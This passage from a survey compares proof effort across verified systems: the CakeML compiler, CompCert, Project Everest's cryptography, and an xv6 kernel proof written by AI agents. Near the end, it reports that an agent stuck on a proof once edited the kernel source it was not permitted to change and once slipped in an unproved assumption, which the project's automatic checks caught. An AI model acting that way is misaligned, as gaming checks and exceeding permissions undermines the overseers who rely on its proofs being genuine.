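Programs that run forever make the proof harder. Functions in HOL4 have to terminate, so each semantics gives the program a limited supply of fuel and stops when the fuel runs out. If a caller supplies more or fewer arguments than a closure expects, the BVL code calls a library routine, which uses extra fuel. The theorem then has to allow for an unknown extra amount, which complicates the proof, so the team designs passes to avoid using extra fuel where possible.

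Later passes don't depend on how the compiler represents closures. In BVL and every language after it, `add5` is just a block of data.

### Chaining the theorems

From the theorem about single expressions, the team derives an equation about the behaviour of whole programs, meaning their input and output and whether they terminate. For a program p and two passes, from language A to B and from B to C, the equations are:

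```
behaviour of pass1(p) in B         =  behaviour of p in A
behaviour of pass2(pass1(p)) in C  =  behaviour of pass1(p) in B
```

The right-hand side of the second equation is the left-hand side of the first, so the final program behaves like p, and the result does not mention language B. Each equation holds only if the program entering the pass cannot fail with an error such as adding a number to a function. The team proves once that CakeML programs that pass the type checker cannot fail this way, and each equation implies the same for the program in the next language. A pass may also require its input to have a particular form, which earlier passes must produce.

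Joining n passes takes n − 1 such steps, because each pass interacts only with the passes directly before and after it. If all the modules in a system can interact with each other, every pair needs a check.

Some passes have a weaker theorem, because real machines have limited memory and CakeML's semantics does not model memory use. The final theorem therefore allows the machine code to behave like the source program up to some point and then stop with an out-of-memory error. Tan and colleagues point out that a useless compiler whose output always runs out of memory immediately would also satisfy this theorem. Users have to run compiled programs to see that CakeML isn't such a compiler.

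### From one intermediate language to twelve

The 2014 compiler translated source programs into a single intermediate language, then into bytecode, and finally into x86-64 machine code. One of its main invariants spanned the source language, the intermediate language and the bytecode. On three of four small benchmarks, the compiled programs ran slower than OCaml's bytecode interpreter.

Kumar and colleagues thought they could add low-level optimisations, such as keeping variables in processor registers, without much difficulty by making modest changes to the bytecode. But the bytecode proved too low-level for optimising functional programs and too high-level for optimising machine code. The team kept the parser and type inference but replaced the rest with a new backend. This backend had twelve intermediate languages when Tan, Myreen and colleagues presented it in *A New Verified Compiler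 Backend for CakeML* (2016).

Each language needs its own semantics and library of basic lemmas, so using fewer languages saves work. But a language that mixes high-level and low-level features needs more complicated invariants, even if no program uses both kinds at once. The team therefore introduces a new language whenever a pass removes a major feature or adds a lower-level one. In 2016 the team expected most later additions to be new passes within the existing languages, and the 2019 version still had twelve languages.

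### Proof sizes in CakeML and CompCert

The new backend has about 100,000 lines of HOL4 proof scripts. Tan and colleagues give this figure in both 2016 and 2019, although their diagram of the compiler grew from 30 steps to 37, so the figure is probably too rough to show how much proof the new steps required. It averages about 2,700 lines per step in 2019, but the total also includes the garbage collector, arithmetic on large integers and the proofs for five processors.

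There seems to be no published breakdown by pass, record of person-years or more recent total. The 2014 paper gives no proof size.

CompCert, the verified C compiler, has better data. Xavier Leroy's *A formally verified compiler back-end* (2009) reports about 37,000 lines of Rocq and roughly 2 person-years of work. Leroy also gives approximate sizes for individual parts:

| Part of CompCert | Lines of Rocq |
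|---|---|
| Four difficult passes, including register allocation and the layout of stack frames | 2,000–3,000 each |
| Four simpler passes, including constant propagation | under 1,500 each |
| Generation of PowerPC code | over 3,300 |
| Library for the memory model | 2,300 |
| Library for machine integers | 1,900 |

Short and long proofs alternate, depending on how difficult the pass is, with no trend towards longer proofs later in the compiler. There would be such a trend if each pass's proof had to deal with all the earlier passes. The last pass has the longest proof, but Leroy attributes this to large definitions and many cases, and calls the pass conceptually simple.

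The nine passes in the table total at most about 21,000 lines. At least 40% of the development therefore lies outside them, in the two libraries, the language semantics and other supporting material. New passes can reuse much of this material, so a compiler with more passes might need less proof per pass.

Donaldson cites a larger total for CompCert, 42,000 lines, of which about 6,000 are the compiler, 4,000 the semantics and 32,000 the correctness proof. That is 5.3 lines of proof per line of compiler, compared with 19 for seL4 in Heiser's table. The difference in size doesn't explain the gap. Scaling CompCert's proof up to seL4's 8,500 lines of code gives 45,000 lines if proof size grows linearly and 64,000 if it grows quadratically, but seL4's proof has 165,000. The compiler's structure may account for part of the gap, and so may the programming language, since CompCert's verified code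 consists of functions in Rocq, which are much easier to reason about than C.

Excluding the compiler code, Leroy's figures come to about 16,000 lines per person-year, slightly above the 11,000–15,000 for most of the verified systems compared earlier. At those rates, CakeML's 100,000 lines would have taken six to nine person-years.

Nobody seems to have fitted a curve to proof size against the number of passes for either compiler. "Near-linear" growth is an inference from how the theorems fit together, with some support from CompCert's pass sizes. JinjaThreads is a reason for caution, because it includes a verified compiler and a quadratic curve fitted its lemmas moderately well. But it also contains many proofs about the language itself, and Matichuk did not analyse the compiler separately. CakeML's code is public, so someone could count the lines of proof before and after the team added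 each pass.

### Changes that affect many passes

A new feature in the source language affects every pass until one of them compiles it away. Between 2014 and 2016, the team added strings, bytes, machine words, vectors and arrays to CakeML. For example, 64-bit words are a basic type of value throughout the upper half of the compiler, so every pass there has to handle them.

If the number of features and the number of passes both double, the proofs have about four times as many cases and the compiler has about four times as many clauses, so the ratio of proof to code barely changes. Proof size can thus grow linearly with the size of the compiler but quadratically with the size of the source language.

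A design decision in one language can also affect distant passes. BVL allows pointers to code anywhere it allows data, so the garbage collector, which reclaims memory the program no longer needs, must distinguish code pointers from data pointers. It does so by their last bit, which is 0 for code and 1 for data. The assembler, at the end of the compiler, therefore has to place every code label at an even address.

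The hardest interaction was between the garbage collector and the register allocator, which decides which variables to keep in registers and which on the stack. The collector starts from the values on the stack and copies everything reachable from them to a new area of memory. The order in which it visits those values affects where the copies end up. The register allocator determines that order, but it runs after the pass that introduces the garbage collector. Any order is correct, but this follows from invariants of the earlier pass, which aren't available in the allocator's proof.

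Merging the two proofs would have solved this, but both were already complicated. Instead, the team added an imaginary component to the semantics of WordLang, the language between the two passes. This component, the permute oracle, is a list of reorderings that the semantics applies to variables as it saves them on the stack. Three kinds of theorem then fit together:

1. The pass into WordLang is correct for every oracle.
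2. For a pass within WordLang, such as register allocation, and any oracle used after the pass, there is an oracle for the original program that gives the same behaviour.
3. The pass out of WordLang is correct for the oracle that changes nothing.

Suppose a program saves `x`, `y` and `z` in that order, and register allocation renames them so that their order becomes `z`, `x`, `y`. The second theorem supplies an oracle that puts the original variables into the same new order. The first theorem holds for every oracle, so it covers this one. Neither the final result nor the compiler contains an oracle.

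The solution keeps the problem inside WordLang, but the team had to prove separately that the oracles for individual functions combine into one for the whole program. For the allocator's heuristics, however, they only had to prove that variables in use at the same time never share a location, without reasoning about the garbage collector. The team verified three allocation algorithms this way.

Adding a processor should affect much less of the compiler and its proof. The final pass uses an abstract set of instructions, and the team proves for each processor that the encodings of these instructions behave correctly. A single shared proof then extends this result to whole programs. Loading a large constant takes one instruction on x86-64 and up to six on MIPS, but this difference affects only each processor's own encoding proof. Kumar and colleagues predicted in 2014 that a second processor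 would take much less effort than the first, though nobody seems to have published the actual effort. Supporting both 32-bit and 64-bit processors affected more of the compiler, because every part must work with data representations for both.

Some of the computing time also depends on the whole compiler. To obtain a verified executable, the team applies the compiler to its own source code inside HOL4. In 2019, translating the compiler into CakeML took about 9 hours, and compiling it took another 24–30. Running the register allocator inside HOL4 on a program this large was infeasible, so the team runs it outside and has HOL4 check the result.

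### What later projects reuse

Other projects can combine their own theorems with CakeML's. CakeML's list of publications includes several examples, and *Baking for Dafny* (2025) describes the approach for Dafny.

| Project | What it is | Main new proof | What it reuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candle (2022) | A verified version of the proof assistant HOL Light | The proof assistant is sound | The compiler from CakeML to machine code |
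| PureCake (2023) | A compiler for a lazy functional language, which evaluates expressions only when needed | Translation into CakeML | The same |
| Pancake (2025) | The C-like language used for LionsOS drivers | Passes through two new languages | The passes from WordLang down |
| Dafny compiler (2026) | A verified compiler for Dafny programs | Translation into CakeML | The same as Candle |
| Brack (2026) | A compiler for Scheme | Translation into CakeML | The same as Candle |

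None of these projects seems to have measured how much work it saved, but the saving must be substantial. According to Zhao, Pancake reuses instruction selection, register allocation, stack layout and the final encoding for six processor architectures. These passes include some of the most difficult in the compiler.

The table and CakeML cover five source languages. With six processors, a separate compiler for each combination of language and processor would mean verifying 30 compilers. With a shared middle part, the team needs five proofs for the languages, six for the processors and one for the middle part. A sixth language would add one proof instead of six. These savings come from sharing a component between systems, so they don't show how effort grows within a single system.

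By 2019, bachelor's and master's students had also extended the compiler with a verified, more advanced garbage collector and a verified optimisation that reduces stack use in some recursive functions. This suggests that a newcomer can add a part without understanding the whole proof, which would be much harder in seL4. However, the languages that CakeML and Pancake share are now harder to change, because a change to WordLang's semantics can break proofs in both.

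## Project Everest: verified cryptography and network protocols

CakeML is unusually easy to divide because all its passes have the same specification. Project Everest applied a similar approach to software whose parts do very different jobs. Microsoft Research started the project in 2016 and worked on it with Carnegie Mellon University and the French research institute INRIA. They aimed to build a verified replacement for the software behind HTTPS, the protocol that browsers use to load web pages securely. HTTPS relies on another protocol, TLS. Its two main parts are the handshake, in which the browser and the server agree on secret keys, and the record layer, which uses these keys to encrypt the data.

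Ahman, Bhargavan and colleagues (2026), in *Project Everest*, a retrospective by 21 of the project's members, describe the main parts:

| Part | What it does | Size |
|---|---|---|
| HACL* | Cryptographic algorithms that compile to C | 212,000 lines of source, 101,000 of C (2026) |
| Vale | A language for writing and verifying assembly code | With HACL*: 245,000 lines of source, 135,000 of C and assembly (2026) |
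| EverCrypt | One interface to the algorithms in HACL* and Vale | 124,000 lines of source, 43,000 of C and assembly (2019) |
| EverParse | Generates verified code for reading messages, given a description of their format | Varies by use |
| miTLS and QUIC | Implementations of TLS and of QUIC, a newer protocol built on it | No total given |

The figures for EverCrypt come from the paper *EverCrypt* by Protzenko, Parno and colleagues, and include the algorithms themselves.

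The team wrote nearly everything in F*, a solver-based verifier that it developed alongside the project. *Programming with Proofs for High-assurance Software* (Swamy, 2020) reports that the codebase had about 600,000 lines of code and proof in 2020. By 2026 it had 1.3 million. There seems to be no published total of person-years. Most of the verified systems compared earlier took a person-year for every 11,000–15,000 lines of proof, and at that rate 600,000 lines would take 40 to 55 person-years. This estimate is rough, because the lines include program code and the rate comes from other teams.

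### Component sizes and effort in 2017

The most detailed data are for the first version of HACL*. *HACL∗* (Zinzindohoué, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2017) gives the size of each component. The F* line counts include the program as well as its proof, so the ratios are not comparable with the proof-to-code ratios in earlier sections.

| Component | Purpose | Specification | F* code and proof | C | F* per line of C |
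|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMAC | Detecting altered messages | 38 | 215 | 28 | 7.7 |
| AEAD | Combining ChaCha20 and Poly1305 | 41 | 309 | 100 | 3.1 |
| ChaCha20 | Encryption | 70 | 691 | 243 | 2.8 |
| SHA-256 | Hashing | 96 | 622 | 313 | 2.0 |
| SHA-512 | Hashing | 120 | 737 | 357 | 2.1 |
| Poly1305 | Detecting altered messages | 45 | 3,208 | 451 | 7.1 |
| Curve25519 | Agreeing on a key | 73 | 1,901 | 798 | 2.4 |
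| Ed25519 | Signatures | 148 | 7,219 | 2,479 | 2.9 |

Two shared libraries for arithmetic on large numbers add another 5,357 lines of F*.

The ratio doesn't rise with size. The best straight line on logarithmic axes through all twelve components that produce C, including four not shown here, has a slope of 0.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 1.3. Counting the shared libraries in full for every algorithm that appears to use them raises the slope to 1.1 and the interval to 0.6–1.6. Both intervals exclude a slope of 2, which would mean quadratic growth in code size. The longest component is almost 90 times the length of the shortest, a much wider range than in Heiser's table. But the same calculation with specification length, the measure closest to the lemma study's, gives an interval from −0.3 to 2.9, which rules out very little.

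Verification effort depends more on what a component computes than on its length. ChaCha20 and the SHA-2 hash functions took about one person-week each. Poly1305, Curve25519 and Ed25519 took several person-months because they calculate with numbers of 130 bits or more. The code has to split these numbers across several machine words, and the proof has to track every carry between them. Components that mostly call others, such as AEAD, took a few person-days.

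Reuse also weakens the link between line count and effort. Ed25519 was the most challenging component in both size and proof complexity, but Zinzindohoué and colleagues spent only about three person-weeks on it because they could build on the proofs of Curve25519 and SHA-512. At the number of lines per person-week achieved for SHA-256, Ed25519's 7,219 lines would have taken twelve person-weeks.

### The library at three sizes

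The cryptographic library comes close to providing the ideal evidence described at the start, a record of one system as it grows. The counts below include specifications.

| Year | Lines of source | Lines of C and assembly | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 23,700 | 7,200 | 3.3 |
| 2019 | 124,000 | 43,000 | 2.9 |
| 2026 | 245,000 | 135,000 | 1.8 |

The output grew by a factor of 19 and the source by a factor of 10, so the source grew as the output to the power of 0.8. Quadratic growth would have required more than eight million lines of source.

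However, much of the C is near-copies that the tools generate from the same source. The exponent is about 1.0 if half of the 2026 output is repetition, and 1.5 if three-quarters is. Nobody has published how much is repeated. The table is therefore good evidence against quadratic growth with the amount of generated code, but much weaker evidence about growth with what the library can do.

### One proof for several processors

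Many processors can apply one instruction to 4, 8 or 16 numbers at once, and fast cryptographic code depends on this. OpenSSL, a widely used unverified library, has a dozen hand-written assembly versions of ChaCha20 with over 10,000 lines in total. Verifying each one separately would mean repeating much of the same argument.

In *HACLxN*, Polubelova, Bhargavan and colleagues (2020) instead wrote one version of each algorithm that works for any number of parallel values. They proved it correct once, and F* then filled in the number for each type of processor before generating C. Setting the number to 1 gives ordinary, non-parallel code. The vector instructions are in a short C file that the team had to trust without proof.

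| Algorithm family | F* code and proof | Generated C | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChaCha20 | 1,511 | 4,083 | 0.4 |
| Poly1305 | 6,447 | 7,136 | 0.9 |
| Blake2 (hashing) | 1,842 | 2,824 | 0.7 |
| SHA-2 | 2,442 | 4,647 | 0.5 |

For ChaCha20, the ratio fell from 2.8 in 2017 to 0.4, although the source more than doubled. It is fairer to compare the generic version, which produces four implementations from 1,511 lines, with the 2017 library's two separate versions, one ordinary and one parallel, which total 2,347 lines. Adding support for AVX512, Intel's widest set of parallel instructions, took about a week. Proving a new algorithm such as ChaCha20 or SHA-2 typically took a week, and Poly1305 took a PhD student about a month to write, verify and optimise.

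### A worked example: fifteen variants of HPKE

HPKE is a standard method for encrypting messages to someone whose public key the sender knows. It combines three kinds of algorithm. In simplified form:

```
encrypt(recipient, message):
    secret, capsule = KEM(recipient)
    key, nonce      = KDF(secret)
    return capsule, AEAD(key, nonce, message)
```

The KEM creates a secret and a capsule from which only the recipient can recover the secret. The KDF turns the secret into a key and a nonce, a value that makes each encryption different. The AEAD encrypts the message and lets the recipient detect changes. The standard recommended four algorithms for the KEM, two for the KDF and three for the AEAD, which gives 24 combinations.

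Polubelova and colleagues verified them roughly as follows:

1. For each of the three parameters, state a contract saying that the code computes whatever the specification of the chosen algorithm prescribes.
2. Prove that if all three contracts hold, `encrypt` and the matching decryption meet the HPKE specification for that choice of algorithms.
3. For a particular variant, supply three implementations that already have proofs of their contracts. One variant uses Curve25519, SHA-256 and ChaCha20-Poly1305.

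The generic implementation has 800 lines. Each variant adds about 10 lines and produces about 380 lines of C. Fifteen variants therefore took about 950 lines, compared with 12,000 if each had been written separately at 800 lines. A new AEAD algorithm would need only its own proof and would give eight new combinations, one for each pairing of KEM and KDF.

The saving in computing time is smaller. The program that specialises the generic code is unverified, so F* has to check every variant again. According to Ahman and colleagues, the solver usually completed these checks without help. When it failed, someone had to print the generated program, repair its proof by hand, and work out what to add to the generic version.

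The most extreme case is Noise*, a later development. Its 40,000 lines of F* cover 59 related protocols and could generate over three million lines of C, or 75 for each line of source. No one would want all of that code, so the ratio is almost useless as a measure of effort.

### Generated parsers and abstract interfaces

Every network program has to parse incoming messages, and an attacker may have written them. In an earlier verified version of TLS, hand-written proofs about parsing took up a considerable part of the effort. EverParse replaces them with a library of small verified parsers and rules for combining them. For example, one rule combines correct parsers for two formats into a correct parser for a message that contains one format followed by the other. The team proved each rule once, so an engineer who uses these pieces to describe a new format doesn't have to write a proof.

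In the Windows code that connects virtual machines to the network, about 5,000 lines of format descriptions, covering more than a hundred kinds of message, produced 30,000 lines of verified C. The remaining work was in the specification, because some formats had no documentation beyond the behaviour of the old code. The engineers had to read and test that code to work out those formats.

Interfaces also kept the cryptographic code out of the protocol proofs. For example, the proof of the TLS record layer relies on ChaCha20 and Poly1305 matching their specifications, and on standard assumptions about how hard these algorithms are to break. EverCrypt's interface goes further and hides which algorithm is in use, so a program that calls it can switch hash functions by changing one line. Hiding details also helped the solver by giving it fewer irrelevant facts to search through.

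Mixing two tasks in one piece of assembly code lengthened its proof. OpenSSL's version of AES-GCM, the method that protects most secure web traffic, mixes the instructions for encryption with those for detecting changes, to keep the processor busy. The team first verified the code in that form. It later wrote a clean version that kept the two tasks apart, and used verified transformations to rearrange it into the fast one. The clean version needed a third as many lines of proof.

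### Shared memory and the TLS handshake

Cryptographic code mostly works on a few arrays that don't overlap. F*'s original method worked well for this code but poorly for programs that change many separate pieces of memory. A proof may have to establish that no two buffers overlap, which means 10 facts for 5 buffers and 190 for 20. A library for doubly linked lists took one team member more than six months. The team later developed a better method, based on a logic for reasoning about separate regions of memory, but by then it had too much code in the old style to convert.

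The handshake was even harder. TLS 1.3 derives its keys in several steps, and some of the information that distinguishes one connection from another enters only at the end. Connections may therefore share intermediate keys, so a security proof for one connection has to consider others. The team also wanted to prove in a single step that the C code was correct and that the protocol was cryptographically secure. Nobody on the team was an expert in everything this required. Ahman and colleagues now think an intermediate model between the code and the cryptographic argument might have helped, but at the time they thought the extra layer would take too much work.

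### Proofs that break after unrelated edits

The number of solver-based proofs that break after harmless edits may grow faster than the code. Suppose that after each edit, a fraction p of a system's N proofs fail for no good reason, and that developers make one edit for every m proofs they add. By the time the system has N proofs, they will have made about

pN²/(2m)

repairs. With p = 0.001% and m = 20, that is 900 repairs for a system of 60,000 proofs and 90,000 for one of 600,000. Cock and colleagues arrived at the same kind of formula for entangled features in seL4, but here the features need not interact at all.

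Everest sends about 600,000 proof obligations to the solver, so an unexplained failure rate of 0.001% would produce six failures in every build. Ahman and colleagues report fewer in practice. Studies by Zhou and colleagues, which they cite, found that 2–5% of proofs in various projects were unstable, meaning that some harmless change could break them. Everest's low failure rate took a lot of work, and newer proofs still break more often. One part of HACL*, which accepts data in pieces, broke so regularly that the team rewrote almost all of it, spelling out by hand most of what the solver had been finding on its own.

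According to Donaldson, such failures hindered the adoption of Dafny at Amazon Web Services. Engineers working on the company's verified authorization engine, which decides who may access what, reported that proofs became more brittle as the codebase grew and that this eventually delayed deployments.

One reason for such growth is that F* used to send the solver every definition a proof depended on, even indirectly. This could amount to hundreds of thousands of facts, so each new library could make later proofs slower and less predictable. F* now leaves out most of the facts a proof is unlikely to need, which has made proofs faster and more stable.

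Total checking time has not grown faster than the code. In 2017, checking HACL* took 9,127 seconds on one thread, or about 0.4 seconds per line. In 2026, checking all of Everest took about two hours on 24 threads, or at most 0.13 seconds per line, although newer hardware and stored hints from earlier runs account for some of the improvement. The solver spends half its time on the roughly 500 queries (0.74%) that take more than a second, and these are usually the ones that break.

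Updating the tools can also affect every proof at once. The team kept HACL* on an old version of F* in 2017 and 2018 because the language was changing too fast, and then needed nearly a year to catch up. The team used a 2019 version of the solver until 2024.

### How much of the HTTPS stack was finished

| Planned in 2016 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Cryptography for TLS | Verified in C and assembly |
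| Certificates, which show who owns a website | Proof that their encoding is unambiguous; parser in OCaml only, not C |
| TLS record layer | Verified for TLS 1.2 and 1.3 |
| TLS handshake | Working implementation without a full proof; security of the key derivation proved on paper |
| HTTPS itself | Not attempted |

The team also verified a QUIC record layer and built the Windows parsers, neither of which was in the original plan. Bert13, a later project by other researchers and some Everest members, implemented TLS 1.3 in Rust with proofs of its security. It divided the work among several verification tools, and no single theorem covers the result.

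Companies adopted the components one at a time. Firefox uses about 17 algorithms from HACL*, and the Linux kernel and Python use others. Since 2021, code from EverParse has checked every message that passes through the network virtualisation software of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft also used the project's unverified handshake in its QUIC software until its standard TLS library supported TLS 1.3.

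For the cryptographic library, the line counts are consistent with near-linear growth in effort, though there are no labour records to confirm it. This pattern can't be extended to the whole stack, because the team mostly finished the parts that were easy to separate. The handshake was the hardest part to separate, and it has no final proof to measure. Size and entanglement may not be the only reasons the proof is missing. The pandemic made collaboration harder, and in 2020 the F* developers turned to deploying EverParse in Windows.

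## The xv6 kernel, verified with AI agents

Project Everest did not complete a proof of the TLS handshake, its most entangled part. A Unix kernel is entangled throughout. In 2026, Frans Kaashoek and Nickolai Zeldovich of MIT verified one such kernel, xv6, in 102 days, with AI agents writing the proofs. They describe the work in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, published in September and revised in October.

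The xv6 kernel, which MIT uses to teach operating systems, has 6,657 lines of C and assembly. It provides processes, pipes and a file system that survives power failures. Several processors can run kernel code at once, and interrupts can arrive in the middle of a system call (a request from a program to the kernel). xv6 was not designed for verification, and the verified code is the ordinary version apart from bug fixes and a few small changes.

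### What the theorem covers

The proof is about the compiled kernel, roughly 8,700 machine instructions, so it doesn't rely on the compiler being correct. It uses the official model of RISC-V processors, written in a language called Sail. Kaashoek and Zeldovich added models of shared memory, the disk, other devices and power failures.

The main theorem restricts what can appear on the console. In the September version, if a user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only `hello world` or one of a few permitted errors, such as a message that the shell could not start the program. The October version covers any sequence of certain commands, across any number of power failures. These commands include writing text to a file, displaying a file and searching text through a pipe. It also covers a sandbox for running unverified programs. If the user does something the theorem does not cover,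 such as overwriting the shell, the theorem no longer restricts the output, but the kernel's invariants still hold.

The theorem doesn't guarantee progress. A kernel that never printed anything would satisfy it, so users have to run xv6 to see that it does something. The theorem also doesn't cover secrecy between processes, which seL4's confidentiality proof does. xv6 can still halt if it runs out of certain resources, such as entries in the table of files in use. The memory model doesn't allow processors to reorder writes, although the RISC-V standard does.

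### Proving one function at a time

If two processors each run three instructions, the instructions can interleave in 20 ways. With three processors there are 1,680 ways. The proof avoids considering them one by one by using concurrent separation logic, in which code may access a piece of memory only if it owns it. Here is how this works for a counter that several processors share:

```
acquire(lock)
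count = count + 1
release(lock)
```

1. An invariant states that the lock owns `count` whenever the lock is free.
2. `acquire` transfers ownership of `count` to the code that called it.
3. No other processor, interrupt handler or device can own `count` now, so the proof of the addition can treat it as ordinary sequential code.
4. `release` requires the code to give `count` back.

Each kernel function has a specification file, a proof file, and a third file that links its proof to the proofs of the functions it calls. The table shows how the lines are divided.

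| Part of the development | Lines of Rocq |
|---|---|
| Logic, processor instructions and other material not specific to xv6 | 265,349 |
| Kernel: abstractions and invariants | 145,938 |
| Kernel: function specifications | 85,030 |
| Kernel: function proofs | 445,970 |
| Kernel: links between function proofs | 3,288 |
| Kernel: device protocols, booting and final theorem | 44,441 |
| User programs and theorems about them | 263,801 |
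| Tests and other material | 12,457 |
| Files that tools generated | 331,166 |
| Total | 1,597,440 |

Linking the function proofs takes only about 16 lines per file. The difficulty is finding specifications and invariants that let the proofs fit together. These take 231,000 lines, or 35 for each line of kernel code. Of the 24 groups of invariants about the kernel and hardware, 13 concern the file system, which is only about 30% of the code. As in seL4, the effort seems to depend more on shared data than on code length.

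### Why the proof is so much longer than seL4's

The whole development has about 240 lines of Rocq per line of kernel code, compared with 19 lines of proof per line of code for seL4 in Heiser's table. But the 240 includes generated files and proofs about user programs.

| What counts as proof | Lines per line of kernel code |
|---|---|
| All Rocq files | 240 |
| Everything the agents wrote | 190 |
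| Only the parts about the kernel | 109 |
| Only the function proofs | 67 |

The third row is probably the fairest comparison, and it is still almost six times seL4's ratio. Size can't be the reason, because xv6 is the smaller kernel. There are several other differences:

- The xv6 proof covers concurrency, interrupts at almost any point, a disk that accesses memory by itself, and recovery from power failures. The seL4 proof covers a single processor and mostly avoids these problems.
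- The original seL4 proof stops at the C code, while the xv6 proof follows every machine instruction, including how the processor translates each memory address.
- The agents often wrote out every step of an argument instead of calling an automatic search procedure. This made the proofs longer but faster to check.

The xv6 proof also started from better tools, because it could use the existing Sail model and Iris, a library for concurrent separation logic. Kaashoek and Zeldovich still had to build a framework, MachCSL, and their 102 days include that work.

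After finishing the proof, they asked an agent to translate it into Lean. The Lean version was about half as long and took about a fifth of the time to check. The ratio fell from 240 to roughly 120 without any change to the kernel, so it is a poor measure of how hard a kernel is to verify.

### Effort and cost

The figures below come mostly from the agents' logs. About 9% of the sessions are missing, so some of the true totals are higher.

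| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 102 days |
| Prompts that people typed | 6,058 |
| Words in those prompts | 160,091 |
| Agent running time, added over all sessions | 2,153 hours |
| Output tokens | 235.3 million |
| Input tokens | 174.3 billion |
| Claude subscriptions | under $3,000 |

The $3,000 cost excludes the rented computers that ran the agents and checked the proofs. Because subscriptions have a flat fee, providing the computation may have cost a different amount.

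There is no record of how many hours the two researchers worked. If both had worked on the project every day, it would have taken 0.56 person-years, or 0.08 person-years per 1,000 lines of code. The kernel-specific part of the seL4 proof took 11 person-years. Atmosphere, which required the least effort per line of the earlier kernels, took 0.25 person-years per 1,000 lines.

At this rate, the project produced more than two million lines of proof per person-year, compared with 11,000–15,000 for most earlier teams. Staples and colleagues found that labour was proportional to proof length. If this also holds for agents, the constant must be far smaller. Agents have since written far more proof. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports on a project that proved security properties of 123 software libraries.

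The link between proof length and computing work may still hold. The agents produced about 190 output tokens for each line in the final development, counting reasoning, failed attempts and lines they later replaced. They read about 740 tokens for every token they wrote, nearly all from a cache of text they had already read. The published totals cover only the finished project, so they don't show whether these ratios rise as a project grows.

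### What the people had to do

Half of the prompts were 13 words or shorter, and most asked an agent to do something like finish the proof of a named function. In most of the long prompts, Kaashoek and Zeldovich made a design decision, telling an agent which abstraction to use or rejecting one it had proposed.

The agents were good at proving a function correct once it had a clear specification, but bad at inventing abstractions and deciding which function or lock should own each piece of shared data. When the design was wrong, an agent often kept adding lemmas and cases for days without getting closer to a proof.

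Three parts of the project needed three attempts each:

1. **User programs.** The kernel has to remain safe whatever program a user runs. One agent tried to describe every instruction a program might execute and everything its memory might contain, with no end in sight.
2. **The kernel's page table.** This table determines which physical memory each address refers to. An agent started adding the individual bits of table entries to every specification that mentioned an address.
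3. **File-system crash recovery.** The agents reasoned about the bytes on the disk instead of files and directories.

Each time, Kaashoek and Zeldovich stopped the agent, discarded its work and started again with a more precise goal. They say these failures were partly their own fault, because they hadn't fully understood the problems they gave the agents.

The seL4 team also lost work to invariants that turned out to be too simple. With agents, such a mistake wastes much less human labour, so it can be worth trying a specification that will probably fail. The failed proof then shows which cases the specification has to handle.

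### The file system

Deleting a file shows why crash recovery is difficult. The kernel has to change the directory, the file's inode (a record of its type, size and number of links) and the map of free disk blocks. If the power fails after only some of these changes reach the disk, the file system could be left inconsistent. xv6 prevents this with a log:

1. The system call changes copies of the blocks in memory and passes them to the log.
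2. Once no file-system operation is in progress, the kernel writes the changed blocks to a reserved area of the disk.
3. It writes a header that lists those blocks. This step commits the changes.
4. It copies the blocks to their proper places. If the power fails after step 3, the kernel repeats this copying when it restarts.

In the agents' design, the proof of every system call had to cover this entire process and show that the whole file system would still be consistent if the power failed and recovery ran on the call's changes. The specifications described individual bytes, so they were very long, and small changes could break them.

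Kaashoek and Zeldovich required a strict boundary at the log. The proof now uses two imaginary versions of the disk. D is what the disk would contain after recovery, and M also includes changes that the kernel has passed to the log but not committed. Under the log's specification, a commit replaces D with M in a single step, and recovery leaves D unchanged. The proofs of system calls therefore don't have to mention the header or recovery.

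Details of the disk also stay on the log's side of the boundary. A block consists of two sectors, and a power failure can occur after the disk has written only one of them. But the part of the header that recovery reads is only 124 bytes and fits in the first sector, so recovery always finds either the old header or the new one.

The log proof still needs M to be consistent at the moment of the commit. This isn't true at all times, because deleting a file removes its directory entry before reducing its link count. The argument is as follows:

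1. An operation has to lock an inode before changing it.
2. The kernel commits only when no operation is in progress, so no inode is locked for writing.
3. Every unlocked inode satisfies its own invariant.
4. These invariants together imply that M is consistent, so D is consistent after the commit.

The researchers also had the agents describe the contents of the disk as inodes, directories and files, and state consistency separately for each inode. For example, an inode's link count must equal the number of directory entries that refer to it. Stated directly, this is a property of the entire disk, so the proof instead gives each directory entry an imaginary token for the inode it refers to. The inode's invariant is that its link count equals the number of tokens issued. Deleting an entry returns its token, which proves that the count was at least one without considering any other directory.

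This is the kind of split that LionsOS needs for invariants that span several modules. It also makes the proof grow with the number of system calls plus the number of facts about logging and recovery, rather than with their product. Suppose there are 10 calls and 20 facts. If every call has to deal with every fact, the proof needs 200 arguments. With the boundary it needs about 30, one for each fact and one for each call. The agents could write proofs much faster than people, but they got stuck on the first design and could finish only with a better one.

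### Revising specifications

Changing existing specifications was the slowest part of the work, because one change could affect many files. The researchers often discovered problems one at a time. For example, when they began proving the theorem about `echo hello world`, the system call specifications were too weak. The researchers revised these specifications many times, and each round took about an hour.

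The limit on the size of the log shows how this happens. Each file-system operation may log only a fixed number of blocks, and the proof has to show that no operation exceeds the limit. This took three versions of the specification:

1. The initial version counted every write. This count was too high, because several writes to the same block take up only one place in the log.
2. The next version recorded which blocks the operation had already logged. This worked until the agents reached the function that looks up file names.
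3. The final version also took account of blocks that other operations had logged. While one process looks up a path such as `/a/../b/..`, others may delete the directories along it. The lookup may then have to free each of those directories, apparently without any limit on how many blocks it changes. But the processes that deleted them have already logged the same blocks, so the lookup doesn't use up more space.

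The third version was necessary because two operations interact through the log. Even with a good boundary, one function could require changing the rules that many others relied on.

Sometimes a proof fails because the program is wrong. An agent couldn't prove correct the function that allocates an inode. In one attempt it changed the kernel's source code, and in another it added an unproved assumption. The project's automatic checks caught the assumption, and the agent didn't have permission to change the official source. The proof had failed because of a bug in another function, which could free an inode too early. The project found ten bugs in the kernel.

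Having agents review each other's designs shortened some of these cycles. One agent spent about two days failing to adapt the proof of the disk cache to a more realistic model of memory. The researchers then had two other agents criticise the design. The review took about ten rounds over a few hours, and the original agent then completed the proof in about two hours. The same approach worked for the inode cache, though it needed more rounds.

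### The cost of later changes

The proof is about compiled code, so even a small edit to xv6 can move many functions to new addresses and break proofs that mention them. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated the proof for a new version of the kernel 26 times and measured the effort for 25 of these updates.

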